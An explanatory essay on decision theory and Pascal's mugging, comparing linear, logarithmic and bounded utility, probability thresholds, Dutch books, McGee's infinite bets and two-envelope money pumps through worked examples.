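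Evidence of the mugger's powers, such as a gap in the sky, makes both a reward for paying and a reward for refusing more likely. It leaves a perfect balance undisturbed but multiplies any slight advantage that paying already has. To break a perfect tie, Lin needs evidence about which choice he intends to reward. For example, she might learn that several people paid him yesterday and woke up with the extra years he had promised, while those who refused got nothing. Seeing him double a few small payments would be much weaker evidence, because swindlers often do the same to win a victim's trust.

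## Curved utility, capped utility and ignoring small probabilities

Lin is safe from large promises only if her credence falls at least as fast as the prize grows. A differently shaped index might protect someone whose credence does not fall at all. Suppose Lin, Logan and Eve each have total wealth of 1,000 units, and a mugger asks each for 10. Each has a credence of one in a million that he will pay, whatever prize he names.

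A person with index f hands over the 10 units if

p·[f(990 + M) − f(990)] > f(1,000) − f(990).

The left-hand side is the expected utility of the promise, and the right-hand side is the utility of the 10 units. Lin's index is linear, so she pays for any promise above 10/p, or 10 million units.

Logan's index is the logarithm of his wealth. Giving up 10 of his 1,000 units lowers it by ln(1,000/990), or about 0.01005. Dividing by p gives 10,050, so the prize has to multiply his remaining 990 units by exp(10,050), which takes about 10⁴³⁶⁸ units.

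Eve's a is 0.001 in this example, which makes her exactly as averse to small risks as Logan is at this level of wealth. Her acceptance condition simplifies to

(1 − p) + p·exp(−aM) < exp(−ac).

The left-hand side stays above 1 − p however large M is, so no prize is enough unless p is greater than 1 − exp(−ac), which is about 1% when c is 10. Eve therefore turns down every promise the mugger can make, although she ranks sure bundles exactly as Lin does.

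The table gives the smallest prize that would persuade each of them at several credences. It also includes a person with Cramer's square-root index.

| Credence | Linear (Lin) | Square root | Logarithmic (Logan) | Exponential (Eve) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 500 | 562 | 646 | 688 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 1,249 | 1,715 | 5,302 |
| One in a million | 10 million | 25 billion | 10⁴³⁶⁸ | None |

At a probability of 2%, the four indices give similar answers, so we can learn little from a person's everyday gambles about how they would respond to a mugger. At one in a million, linearity lets the mugger succeed with a smaller promised prize, but the mugging is possible because utility has no upper limit. Logan's curved index raises the required prize enormously, but a mugger who can promise any finite amount can still promise enough, since "10⁴³⁶⁸" takes no longer to write than "ten million".

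A ceiling on utility stops people from paying for a chance at an enormous prize only when their credence in winning it is low enough. A person with Cramer's first index, which stops rising at nearly 17 million ducats, would still pay 10 ducats for a one-in-a-million chance of slightly more than 10 million. They would refuse to pay 10 ducats for any prize, however large, only if the chance were below about one in 1.7 million.

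### Menger's game and Peters's objection

Menger showed in 1934 that if utility has no upper limit, a St. Petersburg game can be designed to have infinite expected utility. Some prize adds at least 2 units of utility, another at least 4, another at least 8, and so on, and the game offers these prizes in order for a first heads on toss 1, 2, 3 and so on. For a person with logarithmic utility and wealth W, Menger set the prize for a first heads on toss n at W·exp(2ⁿ) − W. Logan, whose wealth is 1,000 units, would win 6,389 units for a first heads on toss 1, 53,598 on toss 2, about 3 million on toss 3 and about 8.9 billion on toss 4.

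A mugger needs only one prize from such a list, one that adds more utility than the utility of the price c divided by the probability p. If utility is unbounded, such a prize exists for any c and any p above zero.

Peters (2011), in *Menger 1934 revisited*, argues that Menger made two mistakes. First, Menger thought it obvious that no normal person would risk a fortune on this game, even though the worst outcome, heads on the first toss, pays more than six times the player's wealth, so staking everything on a ticket guarantees a profit. Second, Menger ignored the price of the ticket. Bernoulli's original rule subtracts the utility lost in buying the ticket, and that loss grows without limit as the price approaches the player's entire wealth. Peters concludes that logarithmic utility sets a finite limit on what a person should pay, and that Menger had no mathematical basis for ruling out unbounded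 utility.

Varma (2013), in *Time Resolution of the St. Petersburg Paradox*, replies that Menger never claimed anyone would pay an infinite price. The most a person would pay for a ticket can differ from the sum that would make them as well off as a free ticket would. Logan would pay a finite amount for a ticket to Menger's game, but he would rather have a free ticket than any sum of money for certain, which is strange enough for Menger's purpose.

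In the mugging, Logan will never hand over his last unit for a long shot, because having nothing would be infinitely bad under his index. But he will hand over 999 of his 1,000 units for a one-in-a-million chance of slightly more than 10^3,000,000 units. Peters's objection therefore shows only that the mugger must leave Logan some wealth, however little.

In *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox*, Peters (2010) derives the logarithm from the growth of wealth over many rounds of a gamble, rather than treating it as a measure of utility. If each round multiplies a player's wealth by some factor, the long-run growth rate is the average of the logarithms of those factors. This gives the figure of 10⁴³⁶⁸ a concrete meaning. If Logan gave a mugger 1% of his remaining wealth a million times, he would have about 1/10⁴³⁶⁵ of his original wealth left, and a single win would have to multiply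 that by about 10⁴³⁶⁵ to make up for the losses.

This reasoning makes sense for an investor who faces similar gambles repeatedly, but it helps little when a stranger makes a single offer. Peters accepts that the argument assumes the gamble can be repeated as often as one likes, and that mathematics can't settle a once-in-a-lifetime decision. Economists have also defended bounded utility against his later work. Andreozzi (2021), in *Ergodicity in Economics*, argues that a paradox Peters presented in 2019 arises only because he implicitly assumes an unbounded utility function for money.

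### Threats against someone with a ceiling

Eve's index has no lower limit, so threats can still move her. Suppose the mugger threatens her with a loss of D units, and paying c would remove a probability p of suffering it. She pays if

D > (1/a)·ln(1 + (exp(ac) − 1)/p).

Lin pays if D is greater than c/p. The table shows the smallest loss that would make each of them pay 10 units, assuming they can go into debt or suffer some equivalent harm.

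| Probability of the harm | Loss needed to move Lin | Loss needed to move Eve |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁷ | 9,215 |
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 10¹⁷ | 32,241 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 10¹⁰¹ | 225,658 |

Each time the threat becomes ten times less credible, the mugger has to multiply the harm by ten to persuade Lin, but only has to add about 2,300 units to persuade Eve. The index that protects Eve from promises therefore makes her easier to threaten than Lin.

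Logan is vulnerable in a different way. His wealth can't fall below zero, but his index falls without limit as his wealth approaches zero. The mugger could get 10 units from him at a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ by threatening to leave him with a fraction of a unit so small that its decimal expansion starts with about 44 trillion zeros. A threat to take everything works at any probability above zero, because Logan would give up nearly all his wealth to remove any chance of having none.

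A person who wants protection from threats therefore needs a lower bound on utility as well as an upper one. If the worst that could happen to Eve were losing her 1,000 units, she would refuse to pay 10 to avert a threat unless its probability was above about 0.6%. More generally, if a person's utility always lies between L and H, and paying would lower it by K, they will refuse to pay in response to any promise or threat whose probability is below K/(H − L).

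### What a ceiling or a floor costs

A person with bounded utility has to refuse some gambles that look excellent. Eve turns down any fair coin toss on which she could lose 694 units, however much she could win. Half of exp(0.694) is slightly more than 1, so the utility she could lose outweighs the utility she could gain, even if winning would take her to her utility ceiling. Because her attitude to risk does not depend on her wealth, she would turn down the same bet if she had a billion units.

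Some ceilings are less severe. A person whose index is −1/w, where w is wealth, can never rise above zero utility, but will risk almost half their fortune on a coin toss if the prize is large enough. With 1,000 units, this person, like Eve, would pay no more than about a thousandth of a unit for the mugger's one-in-a-million promises. With a billion units, the same person would pay almost 1,000. As people with this index get richer, they will risk larger sums, but they will also pay the mugger more.

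Beckstead and Thomas describe a choice that poses a problem for any view that puts a ceiling on the value of happy years. Suppose 10¹⁰ extra years would bring someone extremely close to the ceiling, and what they get depends on a fair coin flip.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First gamble | 10¹⁰ happy years | One hour of misery |
| Second gamble | 10⁸⁰ happy years | One hour and one second of misery |

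The extra 70 zeros add almost nothing to the utility of heads, so one more second of misery on tails can outweigh them and lead the person to prefer the first gamble. This preference is hard to explain as a sensible distrust of unlikely outcomes, since each outcome has a probability of one half.

A ceiling can even make someone care too much about improbable situations. In another of their examples, the people of a utopia have good records of an equally happy past, but can't quite rule out a conspiracy to falsify them. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the records are true. Another would benefit only a few people, and only if the records are false. If the records are true, the world is already so close to the ceiling that helping everyone might add only 10⁻¹² to its utility. If they are false, the world is far from the ceiling, and helping a few people might add 10⁻⁵. Even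 if the chance of a conspiracy is only one in a million, the second policy has ten times the expected utility of the first.

The utopians' choice depends on a past they cannot change, just as Eve's choice between rescue plans depended on her uncertainty about the fate of strangers in another galaxy. With other capped indices, distant lives can affect a choice even when their number is certain.

Suppose someone values outcomes by the index −1/w, where w is the total number of people alive, and can either save 1,000 people for certain or take a 1% chance of saving a million. If only 1,000 other people exist, saving the 1,000 raises the index from −0.001 to −0.0005, while the gamble raises its expected value only to about −0.00099. If 10 billion other people exist, the index is nearly linear over changes of this size, and the gamble is about ten times as good as the safe option. Discovering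 an inhabited planet that nobody can ever reach could therefore change this person's choice. This is a wealth effect, with the number of people alive in the role of wealth.

One could try to avoid this by counting only the value that one's own actions can affect, but Beckstead and Thomas cite earlier work on the problems with this approach. They also note that their argument doesn't require the unaffected people to be far away, because it seems just as strange for the value of helping some people to depend so heavily on unaffected people nearby.

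A floor on utility has similar problems, and they may be harder to accept. In a case like one that Beckstead and Thomas describe, a year of suffering for 10 trillion people is already extremely close to the floor. A person with this floor might then let 10⁸⁰ people suffer instead of 10 trillion if a coin lands heads, in return for giving one person a second enjoyable day if it lands tails. The millionth happy year arguably adds less to a life than the first, but it is much harder to believe that additional suffering matters less once there is already a lot of it.

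Without a floor, however, a person is negatively reckless. For any harm and any probability above zero, they would accept the harm for certain to avoid that probability of some larger harm. For example, they would choose 1,000 years of suffering over a one-in-a-trillion chance of suffering for a sufficiently longer time. Eve has no floor, so she is reckless about losses and extremely cautious about gains.

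### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

Beckstead and Thomas prove that giving up expected utility isn't enough to avoid such problems, because every way of ranking gambles is reckless, timid or non-transitive. Under a reckless theory, a finite prize can be large enough to make up for its low probability, however low that is. A timid theory implies that, however strictly "slight" is defined, there is some payoff for which no increase in size can make up for a slight drop in probability. A non-transitive theory can rank one gamble above a second and the second above a third without ranking the first above the third.

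The proof generalises the devil's series of exchanges, in which each new ticket offers ten times as many happy years with a probability 0.1% lower. The series can start with any payoff that is certain. If a theory is not timid, for each slight drop in probability some larger payoff more than makes up for it. A finite number of such drops leads from certainty to any probability above zero. For example, drops of 0.1% reach one in a million after 13,809 steps. Each gamble is better than the one before, so if the theory is transitive, the last is better than the first. Since the last gamble could have any probability above zero, the theory is reckless.

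Lin and Logan are reckless, and Eve is timid. If Eve applied her index to years of happy life, she would accept the devil's first four exchanges and stop with a 99.6% chance of 10,000 years. She would not trade that for a 99.5% chance of 100,000 years, or of any longer period. If each exchange lowered the probability by only one part in a million, she would accept just one more exchange.

This caution may seem reasonable when someone already has a good chance of an enormous payoff. Beckstead and Thomas respond with a raffle with lower stakes. If a particular ticket comes up, which has a 10% chance, a machine saves 1,000 lives. An engineer offers to modify the machine to save 10,000, but with a 1% chance of a fault that would reduce the number to 999. With each further modification, the machine saves ten times as many lives if it works and one fewer if the same fault occurs, so a second modification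 would make the numbers 100,000 and 998.

Each of these changes looks like a great improvement. After a thousand of them, the machine saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives if it works and nobody if it doesn't, so the chance of saving anyone has fallen from 10% to 9.9%. A timid theory might imply that no number of lives can make up for this drop. If so, at least one of the thousand changes was not an improvement, even though each gave up only a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving one more life.

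A person could instead accept every exchange and still prefer the first ticket to the last. But that makes their preferences circular, so a trader could charge them for a series of exchanges that ends with the ticket they started with. Beckstead and Thomas largely leave this option to other authors, though they acknowledge that their argument could count in its favour.

Given some very weak assumptions, a person who is reckless about finite prizes must also prefer any chance of an infinite prize to any finite prize for certain. For any probability, some finite prize at that probability is better than the sure thing, and an infinite prize at the same probability is better still. The mugger avoided the mathematics of Pascal's Wager by using finite numbers, but someone who accepts his offer out of recklessness will find it hard to resist the original wager.

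Ordinary risk aversion doesn't remove the problem either. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory applies a separate function to the probabilities before averaging. For example, it can square the chance of getting the better of two outcomes, so that one in a million counts as one in a trillion. If Lin used this rule, the mugger would have to promise her 10 trillion units instead of 10 million. As long as the function gives every positive probability a positive weight and utility has no ceiling, some prize is always large enough.

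### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

A more drastic approach, which Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a 1714 letter, is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Philosophers now call this Nicolausian discounting. *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* defends it by arguing that people who maximise expected utility in the St. Petersburg game or a mugging will very probably end up poor for no good reason.

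The simplest way to ignore small probabilities, which *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* calls naive discounting, is to set a threshold, assume that no outcome with a lower probability will happen, and scale up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose a ticket has a 50% chance of paying 100 units, a one-in-a-million chance of paying a billion, and otherwise pays nothing. Lin would normally value it at 1,050 units. If she ignored chances below one in 10,000, she would value it at about 50. She could keep her linear index and still refuse the mugger's one-in-a-million promise, whatever prize he named.

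The one-in-10,000 figure comes from the French naturalist Buffon, writing in 1777. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he reasoned that a healthy man of fifty-six does not worry about dying within the next twenty-four hours, although mortality tables put the odds against it at only 10,189 to 1. The encyclopedia objects that people may ignore risks they ought to consider. Buffon's example also depends on the choice of a single day. At the same daily risk, the man has about a 3.5% chance of dying within a year, which is a good reason to make a will, yet if he considered each day separately, he would ignore the risk every time.

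In a recent defence of ignoring small probabilities, the philosopher Nicholas Smith starts from the rule that one should ignore outcomes with probability zero. Smith argues that nobody has to follow such a rule with infinite precision, so for each decision there must be some small positive probability that one may also treat as zero. As the encyclopedia points out, this argument makes ignoring small probabilities permissible, not required. A person who chose to be more precise and gave the mugger their wallet would not violate Smith's principle.

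#### Dividing a risk

Almost any outcome falls below the threshold if one describes it in enough detail. Pruss (2022) imagines a game that pays a random whole number of dollars from −1 up to some large number. If the largest prize is 99,998 dollars, there are 100,000 possible outcomes, each with a probability of one in 100,000. The game pays nearly 50,000 dollars on average and can never cost more than a dollar, so it is clearly worth playing. But someone who used Buffon's threshold would have to ignore every outcome.

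One could instead ignore improbable outcomes only until their total probability reaches the threshold. Pruss replies that this rule doesn't determine which outcomes to ignore first. Starting with the smallest prizes makes the game look better, and starting with the largest makes it look worse.

The same thing can happen with familiar risks. Suppose a house has a one-in-a-thousand chance of burning down this year, from any of 20 equally likely causes. An owner who thinks of the fire as a single risk will consider buying insurance. An owner who lists the causes separately will give each a probability of one in 20,000 and ignore them all. Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory* that this dependence on how one divides up the possibilities is inescapable if one ignores improbable states of the world.

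Barrington adds that people who ignore a possibility become indifferent to how probable it is and how bad it would be. Someone using Buffon's threshold would not pay a penny to reduce a risk of death from one in 20,000 to one in 20 million. They would also treat a one-in-20,000 chance of dying as no worse than the same chance of a sprained ankle.

Beckstead and Thomas fix part of the theory with what they call tail discounting, which orders outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the two ends of the range, except to break ties. With Buffon's threshold, a player of Pruss's game would ignore roughly the ten lowest and ten highest prizes, which leaves the average unchanged. The homeowner would consider the total chance of losing the house, however many causes it had. The mugger's prize would still be at the very top of the range, so the victim could ignore it.

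But a sharp threshold has absurd consequences too. Under tail discounting, a chance of saving 10⁸⁰ lives that is just below the threshold is no better than a chance of saving one life that is just above it, even if the two probabilities differ by less than a trillionth of one per cent. And if the threshold is 10 in a million, a victim whose credence is 11 in a million will still give the mugger anything for a large enough prize. It is hard to see why such a small difference in credence should matter so much.

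Martin Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, avoids a numerical threshold by proposing to ignore possibilities that would be sufficiently abnormal given the evidence, rather than those that are merely improbable. Any particular result of a fair lottery is improbable but perfectly normal, so this rule doesn't require a player to ignore every outcome of Pruss's game. A stranger with magical powers would be very abnormal. The proposal is still debated, and Smith's paper responds to three objections from Björn Lundgren and Orri Stefánsson.

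#### Combining risks

Ordering the outcomes by value does not solve the problem of many small chances that add up. Suppose 200 muggers each ask Lin for one unit and promise her 2 million, and she thinks each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of keeping his promise. With Buffon's threshold, she refuses every offer if they are made separately. But if the muggers offer all 200 promises as a package for 200 units, the chance that at least one will pay is about one in 5,000, which is above the threshold. She values the package at about 400 units, so she accepts.

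Nicholas Smith's version of the rule lets the threshold vary between lotteries, so Lin could use a lower one when considering many small risks together. She would then need a principled way to decide which risks to group, and the group might have to cover everything she will do in her life. The encyclopedia also reports Yoaav Isaacs's result that Smith's principle, together with another that Smith accepts, sometimes leads a person to take arbitrarily large risks for arbitrarily small rewards.

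Thresholds also conflict with the independence axiom. Suppose Lin can have either 10 units for certain or a one-in-5,000 chance of a million units. The chance is above Buffon's threshold and worth 200 units on average, so she takes it. Now suppose she gets the option she chooses only if she wins a separate one-in-ten draw. The first option then gives her a one-in-ten chance of 10 units, and the second a one-in-50,000 chance of a million. The chance of a million is now below the threshold, so she prefers the first option.

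If Lin has to choose before the draw, she therefore picks the 10 units, but if she wins the draw and can choose again, she wants the long shot. *Probability discounting and money pumps* (Kosonen, 2024) shows that people who ignore small probabilities violate independence and continuity, which lets a trader exploit them. After considering several ways to avoid the exploitation, Kosonen concludes that the violation of independence makes ignoring small probabilities less plausible.

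## Repeated offers, infinite expectations and certain loss

Kosonen's trader exploits people who ignore small probabilities. Lin doesn't ignore any, but a mugger can still take everything she owns if he comes back often enough.

Suppose Lin has 1,000 units and gives each of the mugger's promises a credence of 10⁻¹⁶, the figure Pascal gives in Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging". The mugger asks for 1 unit and promises 2 × 10¹⁶ in return. The promise has an expected value of 2 units, so she pays, and he makes the same offer again. Because Lin has no wealth effect, she gives up her last unit on the same terms as her first, and after a thousand payments she has nothing but the promises.

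If the promises are independent, the chance that the mugger keeps even one of them is about 10⁻¹³, or one in 10 trillion. Lin still thinks she has made a good deal, because she paid 1,000 units for promises with an expected value of 2,000. If he will instead keep either all of his promises or none, the chance of any repayment is only 10⁻¹⁶, but the possible winnings are a thousand times as large. The expected value is the same, so Lin is indifferent between the two cases.

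Logan demands a larger prize for each unit as he gets poorer. When he has 1,000 units, he will give one up for a prize whose size is a number with about 4.3 trillion digits. When he has two left, that number must have about 3 quadrillion digits.

Lin can't make enough payments for her gains and losses to even out. She can afford only a thousand, but she would need to make about 7 quadrillion to have a 50% chance of winning once, which would take 220 million years at one payment a second.

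### Almost certain loss and certain loss

*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, the essay that used introspection to argue for an upper bound on utility, says that anyone who gives in to a mugging is very exploitable. This is true in the ordinary sense of the word, but philosophers usually mean, more strictly, that the agent is vulnerable to a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable to the agent but together guarantee a loss.

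The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains how a bookmaker can construct a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss, against someone whose credences break the rules of probability. Suppose a person gives rain a credence of 0.3 and snow 0.3, is sure that they won't both happen, and gives "rain or snow" only 0.5. The bookmaker sells this person two bets for 0.3 each, one that pays 1 unit if it rains and one that pays 1 unit if it snows. He then buys a bet from them for 0.5 that pays 1 unit if it rains or snows. The payoffs cancel, so the person loses 0.1 whatever the weather.

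In *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, Armendt (1993) stipulates that the bookmaker knows nothing about the world that the victim doesn't. The bookmaker profits from the victim's own odds, whereas the mugger profits from private knowledge that he won't pay.

Lin's credences obey the rules of probability. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved separately in 1955 that no finite set of bets at odds matching such credences can guarantee a loss. If every bet Lin takes has a positive expected gain, so does the total, which must therefore be positive in at least one possible outcome. In the repeated mugging, these are the outcomes in which the mugger keeps a promise. The argument does not extend to infinitely many bets.

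### McGee's bets

In 1999 the philosopher Vann McGee described an infinite series of favourable bets that together guarantee a loss for anyone whose utility has no upper limit. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) gives a version with simple numbers. Ivan will toss a fair coin until it lands tails. The table shows what Lin gains or loses on each of the first four bets, depending on when the first tails comes. A blank cell means the bet is void.

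| | Toss 1 | Toss 2 | Toss 3 | Toss 4 | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | |
| Bet 1 | +3 | | | | 1.5 |
| Bet 2 | −4 | +9 | | | 0.25 |
| Bet 3 | | −10 | +21 | | 0.125 |
| Bet 4 | | | −22 | +45 | 0.0625 |
| All bets | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | |

Lin also loses 1 unit on Bet 1 if the coin never lands tails, which has probability zero. Each possible loss after that is twice the previous one plus 2, and each possible gain is twice the previous one plus 3. A win on any later bet is half as likely as a loss but slightly more than twice as large, so every bet has a positive expected gain.

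If Lin takes all the bets, she is certain to lose 1 unit. Whenever the first tails comes, she wins one bet, and her loss on the next bet is 1 unit larger than that win. If it comes on toss 4, for example, she gains 45 on bet 4 and loses 46 on bet 5. Ivan can therefore ask for his money without tossing the coin.

No finite number of the bets has this effect. If Lin takes only the first three, she loses 1 when the first tails comes on toss 1 or 2, which has a probability of 3/4. She gains 21 if it comes on toss 3, with a probability of 1/8, and otherwise breaks even, also with a probability of 1/8. Her expected gain is

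¾·(−1) + ⅛·0 + ⅛·21 = 1.875.

If she takes 20 bets, she has about a one-in-a-million chance of winning 3,145,725 units and the same chance of breaking even. Otherwise she loses 1 unit. This is much like a mugger's offer. Each further bet halves her chance of winning and slightly more than doubles the prize. Her loss goes from almost certain to certain only if she takes the complete series, because then she can no longer win.

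The table gives two different values for the whole series. Adding the expected gains of the individual bets, row by row, gives 1.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 2. Finding the total for each toss first, column by column, gives −½ − ¼ − ⅛ − … = −1. With finitely many bets, both methods must give the same value. If Lin has to take or leave the whole series, the second value is the right guide because it describes what will happen to her.

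Lopez-Wild, in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*, gives McGee's original stakes, which make the gap wider. On the first bet, Lin loses 1 unit if the first toss is heads and gains 3 if it is tails. The later bets work as in the table, but she can lose 4 or gain 12, lose 12 or gain 32, lose 32 or gain 80, and so on. Each bet has an expected gain of 1 unit, so the first n bets have an expected gain of n, but the complete series still loses 1. Lopez-Wild traces the discrepancy to the size of the possible winnings. If the running totals all stay within a fixed bound, the expected value of the whole series must equal the limit of the expected values of its finite parts, but McGee's running totals have no such bound.

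This makes the bets hard to offer in practice. Bet 4 is unfavourable if Lin is less than 97.8% sure that Ivan could pay her 45 units, and later bets require even more confidence. Ivan could allow for moderate doubts by offering larger gains, but nobody could offer or accept infinitely many bets one at a time at a steady pace. In a passage that *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* quotes, McGee concedes that mortals will never face such a series. He still thinks it would be surprising if people could be rational only because they have finitely many choices to make.

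The stakes need not be money. *Trust in Bayes* restates the argument for someone whose utility is unbounded in human lives or in proofs of mathematical theorems. Ivan could also set the stakes in units of utility, which would make the series work on Logan. Because Lin's index is linear, Ivan can use the numeraire itself without knowing how much of it she owns.

### Paying twice for the same ticket

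Arntzenius and colleagues also describe a case in which a gambler for whom dollars equal utility makes only two trades. They adapted it from John Broome's 1995 version of the two-envelope paradox. Suppose Lin owns lottery ticket A, and a random draw tomorrow will determine its value. It will be worth 1 dollar with probability 1/8, 2 dollars with probability 7/32, and 4 dollars with probability 21/128. After that, each value is double the last and three-quarters as likely. The contributions to the expected value, 1/8, 7/16, 21/32 and so on, keep growing, so the expected value is infinite, as in the St. Petersburg game.

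The lottery officials offer to swap ticket A for ticket B if Lin pays them a cent. Ticket B will be worth 2 dollars if A turns out to be worth 1. Otherwise B will be worth twice as much as A with probability 3/7 and half as much with probability 4/7. If A is worth 4 dollars, for example, B is worth

3/7 × 8 + 4/7 × 2 = 4.57 dollars

on average. B is worth more on average whatever A turns out to be worth, and the difference is always more than a cent. Lin reasons that she should swap.

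The officials then offer Lin a "very special ticket" for ticket B and another cent. This ticket is related to B exactly as B is to A, so she reasons the same way and swaps again. The special ticket is ticket A, so she has paid 2 cents to get back the ticket she started with.

What the officials told her is true, because the relation between the tickets is symmetrical. The table gives the probabilities of the first few pairs of values.

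| Value of A | Value of B | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1/8 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/8 |
| 2 | 4 | 3/32 |
| 4 | 2 | 3/32 |
| 4 | 8 | 9/128 |
| 8 | 4 | 9/128 |

Ticket B looks better on average in every group if Lin groups the pairs by the value of A, but ticket A does if she groups them by the value of B. This reversal could not happen if the tickets had finite expected values. If she instead pairs each row with its mirror image, neither ticket has an advantage.

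Gustafsson (2022) calls a scheme like this a money pump. The classic victim has circular preferences. Lin's preferences among sure amounts of money are not circular, but her preference between the tickets changes with the question she asks herself.

She could avoid the trap by refusing to swap until she knows the value of one ticket. But Arntzenius and colleagues describe a game in which this wouldn't help. Two friends who have agreed to share their winnings go into separate rooms. One learns the value of A and can pay a cent to receive the value of B minus the value of A. The other learns the value of B and can pay a cent to receive the value of A minus the value of B. Each expects a finite gain, so both pay. The amounts they receive cancel out, so the pair loses 2 cents for certain. One person can lose the same way by playing both rounds and forgetting the value of A in between.

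Russell and Isaacs, who introduced Lin, found a related problem with free information. Suppose someone offers to tell her what ticket A is worth. The answer will be finite, so once she hears it, she will pay 100 dollars to exchange A for a new ticket with the same odds. Before she hears it, the new ticket is no better than her own. If she foresees this, she will pay 50 dollars not to be told.

These cases need only two or three decisions, so one can't dismiss them by saying that no one lives long enough to make infinitely many bets. Unlike the mugger's offer, however, they need a ticket with infinitely many possible values.

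### Pricing bets one at a time

Both McGee's bets and the ordinary Dutch book assume that a person who would accept each bet on its own would also accept them together. The philosopher Frederic Schick objected to this assumption in 1986, and Schwarz calls this the "package principle objection". Someone who cares about the net outcome of all their transactions has no obvious reason to make every one of them. The person in the rain and snow example might be willing to pay 0.3 for a bet on rain alone and 0.3 for a bet on snow alone, but only 0.5 for the pair, so the bookmaker couldn't sell them the pair for 0.6.

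Armendt gives the example of a person with 2 dollars who can take the bus home for 1 dollar but would rather take a cab for 6 dollars. They would bet a dollar that a die will land on six, at odds that would pay for the cab, and they would also bet on a five at the same odds. But they would not make both bets, because losing both would mean walking home.

Armendt replies that the dollars in this example don't measure everything at stake, since losing the second dollar also means missing a bus ride. One can restate the bets in terms of what the outcomes are worth to the person. If the person still gives combined losses extra weight, they should also give extra weight to the larger loss when the stakes of a single bet are doubled. Their odds would then depend on the stakes, which the standard theory of betting already rules out. He thinks it is hard to find an objection to adding bets that isn't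 also an objection to fixed odds. He allows that some cases go the other way, as when people pay more for one broad insurance policy than they would for two narrow ones.

Both assumptions follow from linearity in the numeraire. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even when the bets depend on one another, so Lin puts the same price on a bet whatever other bets she holds. Her odds are also the same at every stake.

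Eve's utility is not linear. With a = 0.01, she values a ticket that pays 100 units if a coin lands heads at 38.0, and values a ticket that pays 100 if it lands tails the same. If she owns both, she has 100 units for certain. She would refuse to sell the pair to a dealer for 76, because selling one ticket would turn a sure 100 into a gamble worth 38.0, so she would want at least 62.0 for it. Lin would sell either ticket for 50, whether or not she owned the other.

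Bruno de Finetti, who based his theory of probability on betting odds, knew that risk aversion makes the additive assumption false, but considered it an acceptable approximation. As with quasilinear demand, this is reasonable when the stakes are small compared with a person's wealth, but McGee's bets soon involve more than anyone owns. More recent work also often assumes linearity. In *When No Price Is Right*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2022) let the value of a currency or commodity vary between states of the world, but keep a linearity assumption so that expected utility can represent a person's preferences.

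Evaluating the whole package at once protects Eve and the bus passenger, but it can't protect Lin from a finite series of muggings. If the mugger offered all thousand promises together for 1,000 units, she would value the package at 2,000 and buy it.

### Putting a ceiling on utility

A ceiling on utility ends the series if the gains have to keep doubling. Suppose Lin values gains linearly up to 1,000 units and gets nothing from gains beyond that. She would still accept McGee's first eight bets. The ninth would replace a 1-in-256 chance of gaining 765 units with a loss of 1, in return for a 1-in-512 chance of gaining 1,533 units, which she values at only 1,000. She refuses it and keeps a small chance of winning.

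A ceiling also gives ticket A a finite expected value and protects the two friends from certain loss. If no ticket can be worth more than 1,024 dollars, a friend who learns that theirs is worth that much has no reason to pay for a swap. The other friend, whose ticket must be worth 512 dollars, pays a cent and gains 512 dollars for the pair.

Leonard Savage's axioms, which derive both credences and utilities from a person's choices, require such limits. According to Wakker, Savage did not foresee this when he published the theory in 1954. He and Peter Fishburn discovered it later, and Kenneth Arrow found the same result for a similar set of axioms.

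Suppose Lin can choose between two independent tickets with the same odds as ticket A. Each has an infinite expected value, so the first ticket less a cent is better than any amount the second could pay. By one of Savage's axioms, the first ticket less a cent is then at least as good as the second ticket. The same reasoning makes the second ticket less a cent at least as good as the first. Since a full ticket is better than the same ticket less a cent, each ticket is better than the other, which is impossible. With a ceiling, the first step fails, because no gamble is better than an outcome at the ceiling.

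People have mostly blamed two of Savage's more technical axioms for this result. Wakker instead blames completeness, which Savage requires for every gamble. Wakker knows of no sensible way to rank all the gambles with infinite or undefined expected utility. His own theory of unbounded utility relaxes completeness, keeps Savage's other axioms and covers gambles with finite expected utility. An agent like Lin can therefore satisfy most of Savage's requirements by declining to rank tickets such as A and B. She will still pay the mugger, whose offers all have finite expected utility.

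A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* compares McGee's argument to the sum −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 − 5 + 6 − …. The terms can be grouped as (−1 + 2) + (−3 + 4) + …, which gives an endless series of ones, or as −1 + (2 − 3) + (4 − 5) + …, which gives an endless series of minus ones. Mathematicians conclude that the sum has no value, not that there must be a largest integer. The commenter thinks it is equally hasty to conclude from McGee's argument that there must be a greatest utility. The analogy fits McGee's bets, but it doesn't tell Lin which bets to accept.

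### Accepting any finite number of bets

Arntzenius and colleagues keep unbounded utility and deny that being vulnerable to infinite Dutch books is irrational. They imagine Methuselah, who would prefer even a tiny chance of extra life to a certain dollar, as long as the chance was of enough extra years. His preferences seem perfectly coherent to them, and only an unbounded utility function can represent those preferences.

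Their main argument uses an example without gambling. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and tells a woman in the Garden of Eden to take as many as she likes. If she takes infinitely many, she has to leave the Garden, which she would hate. Whatever she does about the other pieces, she is better off taking each one, because one more piece can't turn a finite number into an infinite one. Yet taking every piece is worse than taking none.

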